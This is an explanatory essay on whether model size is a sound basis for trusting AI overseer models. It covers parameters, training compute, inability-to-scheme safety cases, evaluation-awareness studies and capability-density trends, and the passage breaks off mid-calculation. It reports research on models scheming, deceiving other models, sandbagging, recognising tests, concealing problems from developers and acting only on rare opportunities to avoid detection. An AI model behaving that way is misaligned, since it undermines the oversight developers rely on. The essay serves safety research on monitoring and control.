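# Is model size a sound basis for deciding which AI systems to trust?

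## What model size measures and what it means to trust an overseer

Companies that build AI systems often use one model, called an *overseer*, to check the work of another. The overseer reads what the other system writes or does and alerts a person when something looks wrong. This is appealing because AI systems produce far more output than people could read. How well it works depends on the overseer, so a company needs some way of deciding which models to give the job. A common rule is to go by size. The reasoning is that a small, weak model is a safe overseer because it could not carry out a deception even if its training had inclined it to try.

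Suppose a software company has a new system that writes code and runs it on the company's servers, making several thousand changes a day. The company could use either of two models to check those changes. One has 8 billion parameters and is an altered copy of a well-known model, which an engineer downloaded from a public site where a stranger had posted it. The other has 400 billion parameters. The company trained that one itself and kept records of the data, and in a trial it found more of the bugs that engineers had planted. If the company decides by size and trusts the smaller model, it will choose the downloaded one. That might be the right choice, but it is hard to judge without knowing how parameter count relates to trust.

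### Parameters and training

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. This calculation uses parameters, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, defines as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. The 400-billion-parameter model needs 800 gigabytes and a server full of specialised chips.

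Training sets the values of a model's parameters. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model a huge and varied collection of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters after each wrong prediction. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of general information but has not yet been adapted for a particular use. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology images, for example. *Safety training* is fine-tuning to make the model behave as the developer wants, such as by refusing dangerous requests. The developer adds examples of the desired behavior or rewards the answers that human raters prefer.

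The developer fixes the number of parameters before pretraining starts, and these later steps normally change only the parameters' values. An 8-billion-parameter model still has 8 billion parameters after safety training, and after further training by somebody who wants to undo that safety training. The well-known model in the example and the stranger's altered copy are therefore exactly the same size.

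### Three meanings of "small"

A "small" model may be one that has few parameters, one that its developer used little computing power to train, or one that cannot do very much. These meanings are easy to confuse because the three properties have often gone together. For most of the past decade, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems improved largely because developers paid for larger training runs, and larger runs usually meant larger models.

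Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the usual estimate for the transformer, the design behind most current language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The six has a simple origin. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four operations more. (The estimate leaves out the cost of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, which is minor when the texts are short.)

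Parameters are only one of the two factors, so a developer can raise training compute without changing the model's size. By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 2 trillion tokens and 7.5 times as much on 15 trillion. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of Meta's Llama models. Training compute rose between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B while the parameter count stayed the same. The motive was financial, because once millions of people use a model, running it can cost more than training it, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

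Training compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had found better uses for the later stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques, which train a model to reason at length before it answers, allow a developer to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, though this estimate rests on limited data and varies with the test. The European Commission's guidelines use training compute to help decide which models count as general-purpose, but the Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published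 ahead of 2 August deadline*.

*Distillation* weakens the connection further. A developer trains one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of a stronger one, and the smaller model learns to do much of what the stronger one can at a fraction of the cost. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI points out that when a small model learns from text a larger one has written, it is unclear whether its training compute should include the compute that went into the larger model. A company choosing an overseer also can't tell from a distilled model's parameter count which model it was distilled from.

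### Total and active parameters

Even the parameter count, which should be the simplest of the three, is now often two numbers. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every parameter is used to process every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces one large block of the calculation in each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small component called a router. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes how the router scores every expert for each token, selects the few with the highest scores, and adds their outputs together, giving more weight to the higher-scoring ones. The model's *total* parameters include all of the experts, while its *active* parameters are only those used for a given token.

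*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 284 billion parameters. The model uses only 13 billion of them, less than 5%, to process any one token. Each of its 43 layers has one expert that is always active and 256 others, from which a router picks six for each token.

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a small model depends on why one is asking. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all 284 billion parameters must be held in memory, even though most are idle at any moment, so anyone hosting the model needs room for the total. For estimating training compute, Epoch AI advises counting only the active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 32 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count instead would give a figure 22 times too high. A company that decided to trust only overseers with fewer than 20 billion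 parameters would have to say which count it meant, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is under that limit by its active count but far over it by its total.

Neither count is enough to tell how capable the model is. DeepSeek compared the pretrained versions of V4-Flash and its earlier V3.2, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. V4-Flash is less than half the size by either measure, but it scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks. It scored lower on BigCodeBench, a programming test, with 56.8 against 63.9. That difference might matter a good deal to the software company in the example.

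Larger models do still perform better on some tasks, at least within one generation. V4-Pro, the larger model in the same series as V4-Flash, has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. On a set of short factual questions, the pretrained V4-Pro scored 55.2 against 30.1 for V4-Flash. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weakness on knowledge tests to its smaller parameter count. The gap on reasoning mostly closes when V4-Flash can reason at greater length before answering, and DeepSeek rated its reasoning at the highest setting as comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The same parameters can therefore produce weaker or stronger performance depending on how the user runs the model, so people who use "small" to mean "weak" should probably say "weak" and specify the setting.

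### Two ways an overseer can fail

The word "trust" is as ambiguous as "size". Suppose an accountant audits her brother-in-law's firm, sees that several invoices are fake, and signs the accounts anyway. A trainee who has never learned to compare invoices with delivery records audits the same firm, finds nothing odd, and signs too. The firm's investors get a worthless signature in both cases, but only the accountant betrayed them.

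An overseer can fail in two ways. In a *trust failure*, it recognises a problem and deliberately does not report it. In a *competence failure*, it misses the problem because it is too weak, was badly trained, or was fooled. Trusting an overseer, in the narrow sense, means believing that it will not commit trust failures. An overseer that is trustworthy in this sense may still miss so many problems that it is useless.

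The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. More training would help the trainee, but the accountant already knows how to find a false invoice, and teaching her more about auditing would only help her hide the next one. Similarly, a stronger overseer should miss less, but it may also be better at concealment if it has any inclination that way. A company that picks a weak model to rule out trust failures could get more competence failures as a result, and it should want to know how many more.

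An overseer that cannot spot a problem is difficult to tell apart in practice from one that hides what it saw, since neither flags anything. A company can plant a bug, see that the overseer did not flag it, and still not know why. *Model evaluation*, a research overview from the safety group FAR.AI, treats this as a hard open problem, because a model that cannot do something may look just like one that is hiding its ability. Small models have an advantage here if they are so clearly incapable that hiding is not a serious explanation.

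Outsiders can also make an overseer fail by attacking it. Three kinds of attack recur in the evidence on model size, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines all three.

*Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. It produces competence failures in an overseer, which learns the wrong criteria for what to flag and applies them without intending to deceive.

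A *backdoor* is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker can plant one with poisoned data or by altering the model's parameters directly. According to NIST, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would interfere with the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. When a backdoor makes an overseer fail, that is usually a competence failure too, because someone else has installed a blind spot and the model has not deliberated at all, even if the failure looks like treachery from outside. A backdoor that makes the overseer knowingly conceal a problem would fit the definition of a trust failure, even though the intention began with the attacker.

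A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model act against its safety training. An attacker can use one without access to the training. A jailbreak causes a competence failure, because it fools a sound overseer.

Most of this damage, then, falls on the competence side. That is a problem for anyone who trusts small models because they are too weak to scheme. A backdoored model doesn't need to scheme, because the attacker has already done the planning.

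### Three answers and where they part

The company in the example could get three kinds of advice. The first is to trust the small model, based on the inability argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the simplest form of this argument, which is that the easiest way to be sure an AI is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is to note that it is too dumb to scheme.

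The second is to ignore the parameter count and test what each model can do. Developers already rely on such tests when they make a formal case that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that these cases often assume that a model which does not show a dangerous capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. That assumption is only as reliable as the *elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test. A tester who ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its lowest reasoning setting would underestimate what it can do.

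The third is to ask where each model came from. Its advocates want *provenance*, a documented history of the data, the training steps, any parent models, and who has held the parameters since. By this standard, the download is the worse choice, whatever its size. But such records are often missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models.

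Part of the disagreement is about what a company should worry about most, but a good deal of it turns on matters of fact:

- whether small models are harder to backdoor, or easier to clean afterwards
- whether larger models pick up bad behaviour more readily from harmful fine-tuning
- whether small models give way to jailbreaks more often
- whether a small overseer can catch the errors and deceptions of a much stronger system
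- whether researchers can check a small model more reliably by looking inside it

Someone who thinks ability or history matters most could still use size as a rule of thumb if small models did well on most of these criteria. Good tests cost money and good records are scarce, while the parameter count is usually listed on the download page.

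## The case for trusting small models: they are too weak to deceive

The case for using small models as overseers is that a model's aims hardly matter if it is too weak to plan a deception. In November 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, argued that a capability test was the only reliable way then available to rule out deceptive aims, so the models that developers could trust would tend to be the weak ones. Good behaviour from a capable model proves little, because a model with hidden aims could behave well whenever it suspected that somebody was watching.

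### Three probabilities

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, put the argument into a formal version. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs deals with harm from scheming, and it splits the probability of an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

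P(can scheme) concerns whether a model with a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it is able to do so. The model must realise that someone with opposing goals can affect its success through some kind of oversight. It must also see that it should play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or change the other party's goals, and then carry out that plan. A model that reviews code but never connects its verdicts to what engineers might do to it lacks this ability.

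P(will scheme, given that it can) is the probability that a model able to scheme has goals its developer did not intend and covertly pursues them at some point. The last factor covers the consequences, which depend on how much damage the model could do and on the safeguards around it.

The inability argument focuses on P(can scheme) because developers can measure it by testing whether a model can complete tasks that require strategic reasoning. Motive is much harder to establish, and Balesni and colleagues think the science of it is too immature to support a safety case. Also, because no probability is greater than one, the product of the three probabilities can't exceed P(can scheme), so a developer who shows that this factor is tiny doesn't need to know the other two.

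In an example with purely illustrative numbers, the software company thinks there is a 90% chance that its 400-billion-parameter model can scheme, a 10% chance that it will scheme if it can, and a 20% chance of an unacceptable outcome if it does. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1.8%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the company puts the chance that it can scheme at 1% and keeps the other two figures the same, which gives a risk of 0.02%. If the company has badly misjudged motives and consequences, and those two figures should both be 100%, the risk from the large model rises to 90%, while the risk from the small one rises to only 1%.

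Real estimates would be much rougher than this. Balesni and colleagues warn that probabilities estimated with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated, and they offer the formula mainly to organise the reasoning.

### From "weak" to "small"

The formula has no term for parameters, so the argument needs another premise before it favours small models. Written out in full, it goes like this:

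1. A sufficiently weak model cannot scheme.
2. Small models are sufficiently weak.
3. So small models cannot scheme.
4. An overseer that cannot scheme will not recognise a problem and hide it in pursuit of goals of its own.
5. So a developer can trust a small overseer not to commit that kind of trust failure.

Balesni and colleagues defend only the claim that weak models cannot scheme, and they would establish weakness by testing. Even that claim has several assumptions behind it:

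- The developer has identified every ability that the harm would require.
- The tests cover all of those abilities, or else failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tests are realistic enough for the results to carry over to real use.
- Elicitation has brought out something close to the model's full ability, and the model has not deliberately underperformed.
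- A model that cannot scheme will not cause the same kinds of harm in some other way.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) gives a plausible list of the abilities a model needs in order to deceive. It needs situational awareness, which includes knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. It also needs to choose actions for their expected consequences and to have some grasp of what other people believe and how to change those beliefs. There is evidence that weak models have fallen short in these abilities. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while text-davinci-003, a version of the earlier GPT-3, failed even in simple scenarios.

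The assumption about deliberate underperformance could make the argument circular. Balesni and colleagues point out that a developer can't argue that a model is too weak to fake a low score when the test measures the abilities needed to fake one.

Size is useful evidence here because a model can't hide its parameter count, as it might hide its ability. Balesni and colleagues allow that an inability argument could rest on knowledge of how a system is built, since nobody has to test GPT-2 to know that it cannot process audio. Someone who favours small models can make a similar but looser argument, that a model with few parameters probably has less room for elaborate strategic reasoning, whatever its test scores.

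Suppose a company's small model has a 1% chance of being able to scheme, and its large model has a 90% chance. Both take a test that detects this ability 80% of the time when a model has it and never raises a false alarm. If the test detects nothing in either model, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to 0.2% for the small model but only to 64% for the large one. The same clean result is far more reassuring when there was already good reason to expect it. This is probably the best reason to consider size when test results are available.

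Nobody knows of a parameter count below which scheming becomes impossible, whereas GPT-2's inability to process audio follows from its design. Smaller models are also not always weaker, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat a model more than twice its size on most benchmarks. The GPT-3 result doesn't help the case much either. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so it was not a small model, and *Understanding Large Language Models* leaves open whether GPT-4's advantage over it comes from larger size, memorised data or newer training methods.

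A much smaller model has since done better at deception. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) tested four models in two games, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In one game, every model chose to deceive rather than confess in every run, without being told to. In the other, the models that chose to scheme succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. Deceiving another model in a game is very different from covertly working against a developer for months, but it would be hard to describe Llama 3.3 as too weak to deceive.

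Despite these doubts, size can still help developers decide which models to examine more closely. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, lists size among the characteristics that help staff judge whether a new version of a model has gained enough ability to need a full assessment. It also lists provenance, modality (whether the model handles text, images or sound) and scores on general benchmarks. The full assessment itself is based on the model's ability.

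### More tests for the same money

Small models are also cheap to test. If both of the company's models are dense, running the same test on the larger one costs about 50 times as much, because it has 50 times as many parameters. This affects how far the company can trust the results, because elicitation often gets stronger as developers spend more on it.

The lower cost of testing a small model matters even more when misbehaviour is rare. Balesni and colleagues describe a scheming model that avoids detection by acting on only one good opportunity in 10,000. A tester would need to present about 30,000 such opportunities to have a 95% chance of seeing it act at least once. A budget that covers 30,000 trials of the 8-billion-parameter model covers only 600 of the larger one, which would give about a 6% chance of catching the behaviour. A weak model is unlikely to adopt such a strategy, but the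 same arithmetic applies to rare failures with more ordinary causes. No budget covers every input that an overseer might read, so it is an exaggeration to call small models cheap enough to test exhaustively, as some people do.

### Can small models tell a test from real use?

Good behaviour in a test is better evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model did not detect that it was being tested. Researchers call the ability to detect this *evaluation awareness*. If small models have less of it, their good test results are stronger evidence. It would also suggest that they lack some of the situational awareness that scheming needs.

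Much of the evidence comes from *linear probes*. A researcher gives a model pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other suggesting real use, and records the model's internal activity at each layer. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt defines a direction. The researcher then checks whether new prompts of each kind score differently along that direction. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real-use prompt. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

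Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used this method on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model on 400 prompts and used the result from its best layer. The signal grew with size along a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplies the signal by the same factor. This trend fits the case for trusting small models, but the researchers left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not follow it, citing earlier reports that Qwen's training data had included benchmark questions.

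Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back and measured more model sizes within each family. The study used the same 400 prompts and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Family | Parameters | Internal signal (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
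| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
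| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The smooth trend no longer holds, because Gemma 2 gets worse at recognising tests as it gets larger, by both measures, and Qwen 2.5's results go up and down. The strongest internal signal came from a model with 1 billion parameters, which did no better than chance when asked and gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the questions and found none. The study stops at 32 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a clearer effect among larger models.

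Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But when each model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, a judge model found signs of test awareness in at most 6.1% of any model's answers. Size made little difference within Qwen3, where the share was about 5% at both 8 and 32 billion parameters. Within Olmo3 it rose from 3.2% at 7 billion to 6.1% at 32 billion. The largest of the six models had the lowest share, 0.17%. A company therefore can't conclude that a small overseer failed to recognise a test just because it never said so.

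Commercial models show a similar pattern. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked them questions about where each came from. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's cheapest line, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference may not be due to size, because Opus 4.6 also came out four months later, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in mid-2025, scored no higher than Haiku. The choice of questions alone could shift a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between Haiku and Opus.

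Better evidence supports the idea that small models recognise tests more crudely than larger ones do. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to say whether prompts came from tests and to explain their answers. A larger model then sorted the explanations. In the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations relied on surface features, such as multiple-choice formatting or an obviously invented name, and 0.5% to 2% involved reasoning about why someone might have written the prompt. In the two largest models, 17.5% to 19.5% of explanations involved such reasoning, and another 15% to 17.5% involved recognising a known benchmark.

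Surface features are easy to change, so a tester should find it easier to disguise a test from a small model. Singh and Chaudhary rewrote 200 test prompts to look like ordinary work. This changed the verdict for 47% to 60% of prompts in the three smallest models and for 41% to 48% in the two largest. The advantage is therefore modest, and the disguise failed about half the time even on models small enough to fit on a phone. The models' explanations also may not reflect how they reached their answers.

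Together, these measurements give some support to the claim that a careful tester can fool a very small model more often than a larger one. They don't support a general rule that small models can't tell when they are being tested.

### Deception without planning

A model can learn to deceive by copying people. People hide their motives from employers, customers and spouses, and they write about it at length. A model that learns to imitate human text could pick up the behaviour without working out why it is useful. Imitation takes less ability than planning, so a model might deceive even if it fails every test of strategic reasoning.

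Defenders of the inability argument can reply that copied deception would be clumsy. An overseer that hides problems for its own ends has to choose which ones to hide, stay consistent over thousands of reports, and behave well during tests. If it can do all that, a good test should reveal the ability, wherever the model learned it. text-davinci-003 had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, and it still failed at simple deceptions. However, I don't think this reply rules out smaller lapses. An overseer might occasionally imitate a reviewer who covers for a colleague, and the bug would still reach the company's servers even though the overseer wasn't scheming.

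Balesni and colleagues concede that a person could train a model to sabotage code under certain conditions, even if the model could never have thought of doing so itself. They do not count this as scheming, so their formula does not cover it, and they say that a full safety case must address it separately. They suggest that a developer could show that strict security kept anyone from poisoning the training data, that the model could not cause harm even after such training, or that safeguards would catch the harmful behaviour in use.

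These replies are weaker for an overseer than for most other models. An overseer does its harm by staying silent, which any model can do, so a lack of ability offers no protection. The company would need records to show that nobody tampered with the training, and it has none for the stranger's download. Even a 2% chance (another illustrative number) that the stranger had planted a trigger in the download would be twice the most that scheming could add to the small model's risk in the earlier example.

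Harm can occur without anyone intending it. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that severe harm has often needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

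DeepMind could fairly answer that its argument was only about scheming, but a company choosing an overseer wants to stop the next faulty update whatever its cause. The reviewers also thought that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. If they are right, a company may need to worry first about whether its tests resemble the job.

### Reasoning in many steps

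When Shlegeris made his argument, it was reasonable to ask whether a model could work out a deceptive strategy in a single pass through its layers. But reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. A model that can't form such a plan in one pass might assemble it over hundreds of short steps, as people can do long division on paper that they can't do in their heads.

The usual reply is that somebody can read a plan that the model writes out. Balesni and colleagues distinguish *visible* scheming reasoning, which a person or another model could easily spot in the output, from *obfuscated* reasoning, which the model disguises, and *hidden* reasoning, which appears in no output the developer can see. A small model that can only scheme visibly is still fairly easy to catch. The developer could also let the overseer write only its verdict, since an argument that a model is unable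 to scheme can apply to one particular setting.

Restricting the overseer to answering "safe" or "unsafe" will probably make it miss more bugs, because small models often need to reason at length to perform well, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash does. If the company lets the overseer reason, it should test the model with the same freedom to reason, because a test of its single-pass ability would no longer measure what the system can do in use.

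### How long the argument can last

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Shlegeris's prediction that, for the most advanced models, "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were already reaching the top scores on tests that developers had used to show that the models were not dangerous.

Google still applies this argument in its policy, treating a model below its capability thresholds as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. A model reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness when Google can no longer rule out that the model, without further safeguards, would significantly undermine human control. Recent results suggest that frontier models may not stay below this threshold. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini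 models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios designed to test for sabotage, and that reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5.

If inability arguments fail for the strongest models, developers have more reason to want a weaker overseer that they can still trust. But small models also improve as developers train them for longer and distil stronger models into them. A limit of 20 billion parameters that excluded every model capable of scheming one year might admit some the next. To keep the limit safe, developers would have to test each new generation of small models, and they would then be relying more on the tests than on the limit.

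## The case for judging measured ability instead of size

A size limit may not add much if it stays safe only while somebody keeps testing the models under it. Some people conclude that a company should drop the limit and rely on the tests. In their view, parameter count was only a stand-in for ability. It worked well enough while developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, but developers now have several other ways to improve them.

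### Why size and ability drift apart

Size still predicts ability fairly well among models that one developer released at about the same time. *CogToM* (2026) tested theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe, which deception requires. Llama 2 13B did better than Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 72B did better than Qwen2.5 7B. But Qwen2.5 7B beat two larger models, the older Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters in total. The software company's two candidates come from different developers and perhaps from different years, so it can infer much less from the difference in their sizes.

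Better training data explains a lot of this. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. *CyberCertBench* (2026), which tests models on questions from cybersecurity certifications, found that recent models with 14 to 32 billion parameters rival much larger ones from earlier generations, and it credits training methods, especially the choice of data. But on the same questions, Llama 4 did not improve on Llama 3, and Gemma 3 averaged below Gemma 2.

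Distillation can change what a model does without changing its size. In figures that Epoch AI compiled, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of its own much larger model, R1, and the resulting model scored 62%.

Letting a model reason longer before it answers also weakens the link between size and ability, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a ranking from an independent testing firm, scores Qwen3.8 27B at 262 with reasoning off and 303 at its highest reasoning setting. K2 Horizon, which has only 7 billion parameters, scores 263, about the same as the larger Qwen model with reasoning off.

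### Capability density

Xiao and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much ability a developer has packed into each parameter. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's error on test answers from its size. Another curve, which they fitted with the help of larger models, converts that error into a test score. By working backwards through both curves, they can take any model's score and find how many parameters a reference model would need to reach it, assuming 1 trillion tokens of training text. Dividing by the model's real size gives its *capability density*:

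capability density = parameters a reference model needs for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

MiniCPM-3-4B has 4 billion parameters but performs like a reference model with 12 billion, which gives it a density of about 3. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size could have matched it.

Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density available at any date doubled about every 3.3 months. To see what that rate would do to a limit based on size, take the best 7-billion-parameter model that anyone releases a year from now. Twelve months is 3.6 doublings, so:

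7 billion × 2^(12 ÷ 3.3) ≈ 7 billion × 12.4 ≈ 87 billion

With a doubling time of 3.3 months, that 7-billion-parameter model would match an 87-billion-parameter model built as efficiently as today's best. The slope of the fitted line in the same paper implies a slightly shorter doubling time, 95 days, which would raise the 87 billion to about 100 billion.

The calculation applies only to the densest models, and most 7-billion-parameter models will perform worse than it predicts. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some developers train on data resembling the tests, which inflates scores. Shrinking a good model does not usually produce a dense one. When Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger originals, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect developers had not trained the smaller versions for long enough.

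*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) reports a similar rate. Across more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year, halving about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. The highest average in the data was only 52%, however, so the finding mostly concerns models well behind the frontier.

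More recent evidence comes from K2 Horizon, which by November 2026 had narrowly passed Google's Gemma 4 31B, an April release that scores 254 on the same ranking. At one doubling every 3.3 months, a 7-billion-parameter model should take about seven months to catch up with one of 31 billion, which matches the gap between those dates. The close match deserves little weight, because it rests on one pair of models and Gemma 4 did not have the most ability per parameter of its day, but it suggests that the trend had not stalled.

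Models of a given size have become better at reasoning over time, but not measurably better at recalling facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked open models a large set of factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the founding years of obscure institutions and the specialties of little-known researchers. If factual recall had improved as reasoning has, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

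Li accepts the doubling for reasoning and plausibly explains why factual knowledge differs. Reasoning is a procedure, which better training can fit into fewer parameters. Nobody can deduce the year a minor museum opened, so a model has to store it, and each parameter holds only about two to four bits of factual information. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found the same split between reasoning and knowledge. It estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test.

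Parameter count is therefore still decent evidence of how many obscure facts a model knows, but much worse evidence of how well it reasons. Scheming probably depends more on reasoning. An overseer would need few rare facts to hide a bug, because its instructions and the code already contain most of what it would have to know. If that is right, size is an especially poor basis for the inability argument, which is about the abilities needed for scheming.

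### How far small open models lag

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

Later results fit that estimate. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B had equalled GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, eight months after GPT-5's release. Both scored 42 on the firm's general index, on which the leading models then scored 57, but their strengths differed widely. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 to GPT-5's 46 on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. On a test of factual knowledge that takes off points for wrong answers, it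 scored −42 to GPT-5's −10.

By August, small open models had almost caught up with large ones on that index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion.

The best open models, whatever their size, are not far behind the closed ones. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

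These lags suggest roughly when the inability argument will stop holding for small models. If Shlegeris was right that it would fail for the most advanced models by early 2026, and small open models follow 6 to 12 months behind, it would fail for them between the middle of 2026 and early 2027. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A small model that equals last year's leader on science questions may be better or worse than it at concealment, and a company would have to test concealment itself to find out.

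### Training compute as a legal line

Lawmakers face the same problem of finding the models that deserve attention before anyone has tested them. They have mostly chosen training compute as their measure. The usual estimate, six times the parameters times the training tokens, is often written C ≈ 6ND. For models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives:

- 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP
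- 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

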